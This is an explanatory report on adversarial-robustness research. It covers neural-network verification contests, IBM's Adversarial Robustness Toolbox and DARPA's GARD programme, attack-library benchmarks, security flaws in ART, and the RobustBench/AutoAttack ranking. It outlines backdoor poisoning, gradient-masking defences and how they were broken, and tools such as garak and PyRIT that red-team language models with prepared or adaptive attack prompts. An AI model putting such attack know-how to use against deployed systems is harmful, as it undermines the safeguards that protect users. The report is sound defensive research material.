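Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 tasks. Its team had proposed seven of the 24 groups, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. This does not seem to have given the program an unfair advantage, since it scored 100 in all 17 groups that other people proposed and lost points only in its own team's groups.

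Others can now reuse these ideas easily. Two researchers at Stony Brook built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Vibecheck chooses slopes in the style of alpha-CROWN. Two other entries, from the University of Kent and RWTH Aachen, also use techniques from the CROWN family.

### Limits on what can be certified

The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, but some allowed the attacker to change only one pixel. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the network's design and how much the attacker may change.

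Transformers, the design behind modern language models, are harder to verify. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had to shrink its two test transformers to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. With a budget of just 1/255, the program proved 123 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. The contest's only language tasks check a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which sorts sentences after a separate, unverified model has turned them into numbers. Large language models have billions of parameters, so a proof of this kind for a whole one is a long way off.

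Loose bounds also remain a problem, though splitting removes much of the looseness by using more computing time. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry from RWTH Aachen, uses CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter of alpha-beta-CROWN's total. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the organisers of several groups of tasks had removed those that basic CROWN could prove.

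Splitting is expensive. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 tasks, using six networks that he had trained specifically to be easy to certify. The program ran out of time on 2,994 of them, at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computing without an answer. These are the results for three of the networks:

| Images and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
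|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

At 8/255, the network correctly classifies only 57% of unattacked images, and the program can certify about 35%. Loose bounds explain little of that gap, since very few tasks are unresolved. The program found a real attack for most of the correctly classified images it could not certify. For the wider network at 2/255, unresolved tasks could account for more than half of the gap, so a faster program might certify many more images.

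A proof can also be wrong if the program that produces it is faulty. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no such check for a claim that none exists. ACT, an entry from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, far more than any rival, and received full marks, but the organisers marked ten of its answers on other tasks as wrong. Ladner and colleagues warn that the transformer tasks may not expose faulty verifiers, because the team that designed them had removed inputs with known attacks. Alpha-beta-CROWN lost points for one answer on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

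Most of these certificates cover only small changes to the pixels of one particular image. They do not cover other images, or attacks such as poisoning and extraction. Some networks do badly even on this narrow test. No program proved any of the properties for the contest's traffic-sign networks, even though the smallest change tested was one colour step. Alpha-beta-CROWN found successful attacks for 36 of the 45 properties.

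Some researchers have tried to certify robustness to more realistic changes. One group of contest tasks tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object when its camera moves. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, such as one hundredth of a millimetre.

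## What did IBM's toolbox and the DARPA programme behind it make easier to study?

Certification works only for small networks or small changes to an input, so researchers test most defences by attacking them. Since 2018 many have done so with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free software library of attacks, defences and measurements. DARPA supported ART through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. ART and GARD made it much easier to run known attacks on a model, especially evasion attacks, but helped less with designing adaptive attacks.

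### From a research release to a Linux Foundation project

IBM's research laboratory in Ireland released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in April 2018. CleverHans, the shared library of attack code, had been available since 2016. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, published that August, distinguished ART from similar projects mainly by its focus on defences and on combining them into practical systems.

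At that stage ART dealt mostly with evasion attacks on image classifiers. The August release added a defence against backdoors, a form of poisoning. For example, an attacker might add training pictures of stop signs with yellow sticky notes and label them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with such a note for a speed-limit sign. ART's defence runs the training pictures through the network, records the activity of its internal units and groups pictures that produce similar activity. The doctored stop signs tend to fall into a different group from the real speed-limit signs, even though they have the same label.

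The developers also made existing attacks faster. The Jacobian Saliency Map Attack, for example, fools a network by changing only a small fraction of an image's pixels. At each step, the original version compared every pair of input values to find the pair that would most raise the score of the attacker's chosen class and lower the others. The 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture make about 11.3 billion pairs. But a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so raising the chosen class's probability lowers the others' total by the same amount. The best pair is therefore the two values with the largest gradients for the chosen class, which a program can find in a single pass. This let the developers run the attack on high-resolution images for the first time.

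Version 1.0, in 2019, extended ART to older kinds of model, such as decision trees, and to data in tables. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an article on version 1.4, explains that these additions were especially for business users, whose data often comes in tables. In June 2020 IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM also added it to Cloud Pak for Data, which it sells to businesses. That October, people were downloading ART more than 1,000 times a week, according to slides IBM presented to the foundation's AI branch, LF AI (2020).

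The same branch, now the LF AI & Data Foundation, moved ART to its "graduate" level in December 2021, which made the project eligible for a voting seat on the foundation's technical council. A co-chair of one of the foundation's committees said the contributors and users he dealt with included Intel, Microsoft, General Motors, the University of Chicago, Johns Hopkins University and Kyushu University. Beat Buesser, an IBM researcher, still led the project.

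### How the toolbox works

Models come from many different programming frameworks, and an attack written for one framework will not run on another. ART solves this with a wrapper, a layer of code around the model that gives every attack the same way to communicate with it. A test of an image classifier has four steps:

1. **Wrap the model.** The developer gives ART the trained model and a few facts about it, such as the size of its input images and the range of values a pixel may take. The wrapper can then return the model's prediction for any input and, if the model has gradients, the gradient as well.
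2. **Choose an attack.** The developer picks one from the library and sets its options, such as a budget of 8/255. The attack sends images to the wrapper, uses the answers to alter them, and returns the altered versions.
3. **Measure the result.** The developer runs the altered images through the model and counts how many it still classifies correctly. ART also includes other measures, among them the CLEVER score.
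4. **Add a defence and repeat.** Some defences clean up the input before the model receives it, some use adversarial training, and others flag suspicious inputs while the model is running. A developer can combine several.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists nine supported frameworks. If programmers had to write each of the toolbox's 74 current attacks separately for nine frameworks, they would need 666 programs. If each framework has a wrapper with a common interface, they need only 74 attacks and nine wrappers. The real saving is smaller because some attacks work only on some models. A gradient attack, for instance, can't run on a decision tree.

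This design makes standard tests easy to run, but it doesn't show whether a test suits the defence. A standard gradient attack, for example, is the wrong test for a defence that hides the gradient. IBM's developers recognised the problem in 2018, when they described adaptive attackers as "a key next step". Version 1.5 added a tool that plots accuracy against a rising attack budget and checks for signs of hidden gradients, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.5.0*, a copy of the release notes. The tool can show developers that a result is suspect, but they still have to design the attack that would confirm or refute it.

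### What the toolbox covers best

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 free toolkits on GitHub, the website where most of these projects keep their code. They classed a toolkit as active if someone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. These are seven of the 28:

| Toolkit | Origin | Attacks | Defences | Last change | Status |
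|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Industry | 74 | 37 | 2025 | Active |
| Counterfit | Industry | 82 | 0 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | University | 55 | 0 | 2024 | Inactive |
| CleverHans | University | 18 | 1 | 2023 | Inactive |
| TextAttack | University | 16 | 0 | 2025 | Inactive |
| PromptBench | Industry | 7 | 0 | 2024 | Archived |
| LLMart | Industry | 6 | 0 | 2025 | Active |

The 28 toolkits contain 585 attacks and 116 defences, or about five attacks for every defence. Fifteen of the toolkits have no defences. ART alone supplies almost a third of the defences, which is consistent with IBM's early promise to focus on them. The totals count a method once for each toolkit that includes it. Microsoft's toolkit, Counterfit, builds on ART and similar libraries, so many of its 82 attacks probably come from those libraries.

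Evasion makes up 89.1% of the attack coverage that Owotogbe and colleagues recorded across the toolkits. A researcher can choose from dozens of ready-made evasion attacks, but may have to write the code first to study poisoning or extraction. That difference in effort could influence which topic a student chooses. But most research was about evasion before these toolkits existed, so their contents also reflect what researchers were already doing, and the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

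ART is broader than most of its rivals. Since version 1.4, in 2020, it has covered all four classic types of attack. It includes three ways to attack the privacy of training data: finding out whether a person's record was in the data, working out missing details of a known record, and reconstructing a typical example of each class. IBM said it added these because data-protection rules made businesses especially interested in this threat.

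In its article, IBM demonstrates the first of these attacks on a model trained on tabular data, then tests two defences: adding random noise during training and anonymising the data beforehand. Both made the attack less successful, and IBM reports little loss of accuracy. Both defences came from other IBM research and work directly with ART, so a user who follows the example learns to measure a privacy problem and reduce it with IBM's methods. These defences are reasonable, but a newcomer will find them sooner than rival methods that need extra programming.

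Recent additions have again concentrated on evasion. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0* lists two new evasion attacks (SNAL and ReACG) and BEYOND, a method for detecting adversarial examples. According to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, the main new method in version 1.20 was GREAT Score, which uses image-generating models to measure robustness to altered inputs. None of these four additions deals with poisoning, extraction or inference.

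### What DARPA asked for

DARPA did not commission ART. It called for GARD proposals in February 2019, ten months after ART's release, and DARPA (2021) states that the toolbox "was originally developed outside of the GARD program". The agency's programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, includes ART among the products that GARD researchers "generated", but the dates support the 2021 account. DARPA's funding came later, and PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18*, the project's download page, acknowledges partial support under a DARPA contract.

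DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), criticised existing defences for working only against particular attacks. Even adversarial training, which DARPA considered promising, protected only against changes measured in one predetermined way. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests to compare them. It planned a four-year programme in three phases, starting in December 2019.

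Each team working on defences had to cover still images and either audio or video. The tests were to use large datasets, attackers with different amounts of knowledge, and at least one physical scenario in each phase, such as stickers on a road sign. This range was much wider than that of most earlier research, which had focused on small digital changes to small pictures.

The call also ruled several subjects out:

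- theft of data, attacks on privacy, and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model
- attacks on military or other government systems
- ordinary cybersecurity for systems that happen to use machine learning
- robustness to random noise
- methods that only detect attacks

IBM added privacy and extraction attacks to ART during GARD's planned first year, although DARPA had excluded privacy and data theft, so business demand is the more likely reason for them. Other additions match DARPA's priorities. Version 1.4 introduced support for speech recognition and for object detection (finding and labelling the objects in a picture). Later releases added patch attacks that allow for a change of viewing angle, as well as support for another speech recogniser, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.6.0* and *1.7.0*. GARD's teams needed these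 tools, though IBM might have built them anyway.

### How GARD planned to score a defence

DARPA defined two scores, based on four measurements of accuracy. N is the accuracy of an undefended system with no attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new one. The scores are:

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

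improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

DARPA called these the Defense Figure of Merit and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% under attack. An existing defence raises the second figure to 40%, and a new one raises it to 58%. The new defence recovers 48 of the 80 points lost, a score of 0.6. Its improvement score is 48/30, or 1.6. It would pass the first phase and fail the second:

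| Type of data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: recovery | over 0.3 | over 0.7 | over 0.95 |
| Images: improvement | over 1.3 | over 2 | over 3 |
| Sound and video: recovery | over 0.3 | over 0.7 | over 0.95 |
| Sound and video: improvement | over 1.3 | over 10 | over 100 |

The final targets become impossible to reach once a moderately good defence exists. The improvement score is the new defence's recovery divided by the old defence's recovery, and recovery can't realistically exceed 1. To score above 3, the old defence must have recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. In the example it recovered 37.5%, so even a perfect new defence would score only 2.67. For audio and video, the old defence would have to recover less than 1%. DARPA may have expected existing defences to be that weak, since it noted how little work existed on audio and video.

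Both scores also depend on the strength of the attack. If a better attack reduced the new defence's accuracy from 58% to 20%, its recovery score would fall from 0.6 to 0.125. GARD relied on published attacks and did not let its teams invent new ones to advance their research. The evaluators could adapt published attacks to each scenario, but the rule left less room for attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. To guard against another source of bias, DARPA barred any organisation that won an award to build defences from also winning the award to build the tests.

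### The shared tools

Five organisations produced GARD's public tools: IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the contractor Two Six Technologies, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Intel worked with the Georgia Institute of Technology on another GARD team.

The main product was Armory, a testbed for repeating evaluations under the same conditions. A researcher supplies a defence and picks a scenario, which sets the data, the task and the attacker's abilities. Armory takes its attacks and its connections to models largely from ART, and MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios. A research group could therefore test a defence on a realistic problem that was already set up.

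APRICOT, short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, is a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. Physical attacks are hard to reproduce because the result changes with lighting, distance and camera angle. With a shared dataset, two groups can test their defences on the same examples and compare the results. However, the set of patches is fixed, so it contains no attacks adapted to new defences.

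Google Research published a set of defences that it knew to be broken. Each represents a common idea for a defence, and researchers practise by finding out why it fails. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD in 2021, said the aim was to help people understand how their ideas really work and avoid common mistakes. Of all GARD's products, this one deals most directly with the weakness of ready-made attacks, because researchers learn to design their own. It also depends most on the user, since a researcher can run Armory without doing the exercises.

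### The handover to the military

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the whole defence department adopt AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

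Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, but the remarks DefenseScoop reported included no scores that could be compared with the 2019 targets. A state-of-the-art defence in this field may still fail often. The public tools are better evidence of what GARD achieved, because anyone can inspect them.

Turek added that the military could customise the tools for its own needs. HEART does this by extending ART for military use. SABER, GARD's successor at DARPA, tests AI-equipped battlefield systems by attacking them. GARD was presented as basic research and excluded military systems, so the later work has moved from general methods to particular uses.

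### When two versions of the same attack disagree

A shared library can spread mistakes as well as good methods. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries, including ART, and from the attack inventors' own code. Each implementation ran on nine image classifiers with its default settings, apart from a few adjustments. Each attack could query the model at most 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

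They scored each attack by how quickly the model's accuracy fell as the budget grew. On a graph of accuracy against budget, a stronger attack leaves a smaller area under the curve. The score compares that area with the result of the best attack on each image:

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

ρ is the model's normal accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attacks fool it on every image. A is the area for the attack under test, and A* is the area for the best attacks combined. If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, the box has an area of 9. If A* is 3 and A is 5, the attack scores 4/6, or 67%. An attack that never succeeds scores zero.

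The most surprising result was for APGD, a widely used attack that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes to an image, the inventors' code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored about 26%. The gap was smaller with the more common L∞ budget, at 97.5% to 77.5%. A researcher using ART's default version under the same conditions could overstate a model's robustness.

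Cinà and colleagues traced the L1 gap to the number of random starting points for the attack, which is five in ART and one in the inventors' code. Extra starts usually help if there is time for them, but here they used up the query allowance. APGD works with a fixed perturbation budget, so the testers ran it at about ten budgets to find the smallest that worked, which left around 200 queries for each. Five starts could use 1,000 queries per budget, so the attack could run out after two budgets. ART's version therefore suited this test poorly, but it might do well in one with a larger query allowance. The inventors' entry in the L1 ranking is also a variant designed specifically for L1 budgets, so part of the gap may come from a difference in method.

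The inventors' code wasn't always the best either. On ImageNet, with the L∞ budget, it scored 39.1%, while a version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The two versions used different formulas for the error that the attack tries to increase. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. The three they describe in detail were in Foolbox, the TorchAttacks library and one inventor's own code.

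Two of the AttackBench researchers, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, wrote AdvLib, which did very well in the rankings. Members of the team also invented several of the top-ranked attacks, so the people who chose the benchmark's rules also knew these attacks best. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the team published its code so that others could check them.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advised users to check an attack's code carefully before relying on it. The advice is sound, but it leaves users with work that a shared library was supposed to save them. Checking matters more for ART than for most libraries because other tools, including Armory and Counterfit, build on ART, so a poor default in it can affect the results of people who have never opened its code.

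### Who keeps the toolbox working

Toolkits need constant upkeep because the frameworks they connect to keep changing, but most don't get it. In January 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues classed five of their 28 toolkits as active, 22 as inactive and one as archived, meaning its owner had closed it to changes. Their two estimates of how long a typical toolkit lasts before going six months without a change are 2.9 and 3.4 years. An inactive toolkit may still work, but it becomes less likely to run with current frameworks or include recent attacks.

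CleverHans has more stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, than any other toolkit in the study, but nobody has changed its main code since 2023. Company backing may help a toolkit last. In the study's table, two of the seven toolkits attributed to industry were active, compared with three of the 20 from universities. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but a difference would make sense because a company can pay someone to keep working on a toolkit, whereas a student who writes one for a doctorate eventually leaves.

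ART has outlasted most of its rivals and still attracts users. It gained 837 GitHub stars in 2025, close to its record for a year. According to pepy.tech, the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* package has been downloaded 1.9 million times in total and about 27,700 times in a recent 30-day period. Those counts include automated downloads by testing systems, so the number of people who downloaded it is far smaller.

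Development has slowed, however. Version 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, was still the newest in June 2026, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which puts the usual gap between ART's releases at about five weeks. By the time of the study, the maintainers had closed 296 of the code changes proposed in 2021 and 60 of those proposed in 2024.

LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a Linux Foundation page that monitors the project, counts contributors from 126 organisations but only three active maintainers who can approve changes. It rates the project's health as "Fair" and gives a median response time of 30 days.

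The slowdown overlaps with the end of DARPA's funding, but the number of closed proposals began to fall in 2022, while GARD was still running. It is just as plausible that ART needs fewer changes now that it is mature, or that researchers have moved to language models.

Slow upkeep also has consequences for security. On 12 May 2026 the US government's vulnerability database published an entry on a serious flaw in ART, NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026). The flaw is in a component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs automatically. The component accepts the name of an error formula as text and runs that text as program code, so an attacker who can supply the text can take over the computer that runs the test. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10.

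Averlon's *CVE-2026-31230* describes a related flaw that works in the same way through other settings. Tenable's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) describes another, which lets an attacker hide a program inside a model file. The program runs when ART loads the model for testing. This is a particular danger in a security tool, because people use such tools to examine models they don't yet trust.

The flaws affect only people who use the Kubeflow component, and only if an attacker can reach its settings or model files. Most researchers who run ART on their own computers are probably safe from them. But the flaws were present in the latest release, and *CVE-2026-31228 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), an entry that the software company Red Hat last updated on 22 June, listed no fixed version.

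### Toolkits for language models

Only three of the 28 toolkits that Owotogbe and colleagues studied were mainly for large language models. One of them, PromptBench, gained 1,386 stars in 2023, more than any other toolkit in the study gained in any year. Despite this popularity, it was the only one of the three that its owner had archived by January 2026.

The study leaves out two better-known examples, Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak, possibly because of how it searched. Owotogbe and colleagues took their 43 search terms from the documentation of 11 older toolkits and examined only the first ten results for each. People who test language models often use other terms, such as "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The study is therefore a good guide to the tools that grew out of research on image classifiers, but not to the newer ones.

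Garak scans a model by sending it a large collection of prepared prompts and checking the replies for signs of failure. PyRIT lets a tester build longer attacks, including conversations in which a second model writes the prompts and adapts them to the replies. Each tool has a common way to connect to different models, as ART does, and lets the user swap one attack for another.

Tools for testing language models differ from ART in how they decide whether an attack has worked. With an image classifier, the program checks that the change to the image is within a set limit and that the resulting label is wrong. Text has no equally natural limit, and a reply can be harmful, harmless or somewhere in between. The tester therefore has to choose a scorer, which may be a list of forbidden phrases or another language model. If the scorer misses harmful replies, the model under test looks safer than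 it is, and if it flags harmless ones, the model looks less safe. Two groups using different scorers can therefore send the same prompts to the same model and report different results.

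## How do shared benchmarks decide which defences count as working?

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers that university researchers started in 2020, scores a defence by the share of test pictures the model still classifies correctly under four standard attacks. Each attack may change a picture only up to a fixed limit. The leading model on the main list scores 73.71%, compared with 65.87% for the leader in late 2020. Benchmarks for language models instead count how often attackers get harmful answers from a model or take control of an agent. Poor results on such a benchmark are good evidence that a defence fails, but good results are weaker evidence that it works, because someone may later write an attack for that particular defence.

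### Defences that failed when other people tested them

The inventors of a defence usually tested it themselves, and their results often did not hold up when others tested it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full access to the model, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for designs that hid the gradient from attackers. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's inventors had set for the attacker.

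The team needed a different technique for each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences passed the picture through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. For these the team invented Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the substitution that the CLEVER researchers later adopted. Other defences altered each picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one random draw pointed the attacker in the wrong direction. The team averaged the gradient over many draws to find a change that worked on average. A few defences first ran a long clean-up calculation on the picture, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. For these the team searched only among pictures that the clean-up would leave unchanged.

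Four of the seven defences were left with 0% accuracy. The one that partly survived kept 55% accuracy on a simple set of handwritten digits. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger of them still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when attackers could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its full range. RobustBench listed that model at 44.04% in late 2020, so two more years of better attacks had lowered its accuracy by only about three points.

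Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defence papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The four researchers, from Stanford, Google, the University of Tübingen and MIT, attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one. In most cases they reduced the model's accuracy to that of an undefended model.

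Tramèr and colleagues needed no new mathematics to break these defences. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All, for example, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output change abruptly, so the gradient is of little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found that in such cases a simple attack with a well-chosen goal often worked better than the complicated ones the defences' inventors had tried.

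The team picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not a failure rate for defences in general. However, the team chose them before attacking them and reported every result. The study's main conclusion was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all 13. That is a problem for ranking many models, because a ranking requires a test that runs the same way each time.

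### What RobustBench requires and excludes

Several groups had already tried to build a fair comparison. Contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they showed only the best defences at the time. A platform called DEEPSEC averaged a model's results over several attacks, although a real attacker would use the one that worked. RobustML, a website that collected adaptive attacks on published defences, depended on volunteers, who submitted too few of them.

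Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid these weaknesses with *RobustBench*. The eight researchers worked at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne, Princeton and Purdue, and none listed a company affiliation. They acknowledged mostly public funders, including the German research ministry, the US National Science Foundation, and research offices of the US Army and Navy.

Anyone may enter a model if a public paper describes the method and the developers share the trained network. The RobustBench team then runs the test itself. The attacker has full access to the model, and the budget is the same for every entry on a list. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and 4/255 for ImageNet's larger pictures. CIFAR-10 also has a list with an L2 budget of 0.5.

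The team excludes three kinds of defence:

- those with a gradient of zero, for instance because they round the input
- those with any randomness, so that the same picture may get different answers
- those that run an optimisation loop on each picture before classifying it

The kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes closely match the three ways of hiding a gradient that Athalye and colleagues had identified. Croce and colleagues reason that an automatic test can be accurate without adaptive attacks as long as nobody enters a defence that needs them. This is a sensible response to the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues, but the ban on randomness, for example, keeps out randomised smoothing, which offers certified robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may bias the ranking, and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

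### How AutoAttack scores a model

RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks whose settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing poor ones:

1. APGD, the attack that adjusts its own step size, follows the gradient of the error that developers normally use in training.
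2. A second version of APGD uses a different measure of error, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. It succeeds if that change is within the budget.
4. Square Attack does not use the gradient at all. It makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake.

The second measure of error, the difference of logits ratio, counters a simple way of hiding a model's gradient. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the model's answers stay the same, but the usual error becomes so small that a computer may round its gradient to zero. The ratio divides the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, here 2, by the gap between first and third place, here 4. The result is 0.5 before and after the multiplication,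 so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

A picture counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. For example, a model might classify 90 of 100 pictures correctly. One attack breaks 30 of those 90 and another breaks 35. Because 20 pictures fall to both, the attacks together break 45, which leaves a robust accuracy of 45%. The first attack alone would have given 60% and the second 55%, and averaging the two, as DEEPSEC does, would have given 57.5%.

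AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence to save time. In the example, the second attack would be tried only on the 60 pictures that the first failed to break, and would break 15 of them. A demonstration on the download page for Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench* uses a real model and 50 pictures, 46 of which the model classifies correctly. The first version of APGD breaks 19 and the second breaks one more, which leaves 26 of the 50, or 52%. A simpler attack from the Foolbox library had left 58%.

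The software also gives a warning when its result looks doubtful. Square Attack uses less information than the other three attacks, so it should rarely succeed where they fail. If it lowers the model's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the others have run, the gradient they rely on is probably misleading. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, whose inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and the RobustBench team then reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one.

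Outsiders may also submit their own attacks, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. A model's score can therefore fall long after it joined the list.

### The leading scores and what they cost

These models have led the main list, which covers CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, since it opened:

| Date of paper | Institutions | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
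| October 2020 | DeepMind | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | DeepMind | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Georgia Tech and Intel | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Firms contributed to four of the five, and two came from university-company partnerships. Georgia Tech and Intel had also worked as a team in DARPA's GARD programme. Livermore, the current leader, is a US government laboratory.

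The list had 46 models in the 2021 workshop paper *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, and has since grown to 98. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that none of the 98 dates from later than 2024. Researchers may have run out of easy improvements or moved to language models, or the organisers may have added fewer entries. People still use the test, but not always in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which also ranks Livermore's model first, used a quarter of the test pictures and left out FAB. It estimates that this raised its figures about half a point above RobustBench's. That is nearly as large as the 0.61-point gap between the top two models on the list, which amounts to 61 pictures out of 10,000.

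Bunzel names a different leader, a model with a robust accuracy of 75.28% that uses MeanSparse, a modification developers add to a network after training. The project's own table lists this model at 73.10%, below Livermore's unmodified network of the same design. A second MeanSparse model scores 68.94%, while the Georgia Tech and Intel network it resembles scores 71.07%. The 75.28% figure is probably the AutoAttack result, and someone later found a better attack. If so, MeanSparse raised the score on the standard test without making the network any harder to fool. The organisers accepted attacks from outsiders in the hope of catching this kind of mistake.

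*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Livermore reached the top. The team trained its best network on 300 million artificial pictures, whereas the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 real ones. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Adversarial training takes more computing than ordinary training because the program must attack each picture before learning from it. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much.

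They also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to predict how far this approach could go. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. At the same assumed speed, one of those processors would take about four weeks to perform 10²¹ operations. Many university groups could afford that, even though real training runs more slowly. But they may not be able to afford the series of experiments that revealed the best combination of network size and data.

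The improvement came from choosing that combination better as well as from computing power. The better choice let Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with 20% fewer operations to train the network and 70% fewer to run it.

### What the budget and the small pictures favour

The benchmark's rules make adversarial training the safest way to a high rank. In 2021 Croce and colleagues noted that the best entries were all variants of it, with additions such as more data. This is partly because adversarial training works, as Athalye and colleagues had found before the benchmark existed. But its developers can also train a network on attacks much like those in the test, with exactly the same limit on how much an image can be changed. The rules also exclude randomised defences and those that clean up the image with an optimisation loop.

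Working with small pictures takes less computing power. Bunzel counted 186 robust models on four of RobustBench's lists. Of these, 156, or 84%, classify pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the other 30 are for ImageNet. A model's success at telling frogs from lorries in CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a camera could pick out a pedestrian in a busy street.

A high rank is also weak evidence that a defence resists other kinds of change. RobustBench's download page gives results for three adversarially trained networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. They classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Fog is an unfavourable example, because adversarial training improves the average result over many kinds of distortion, but it shows that resistance to small changes does not always extend to large ones. Physical patches like those in the APRICOT dataset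 fall outside the benchmark's limits on how much an image can change.

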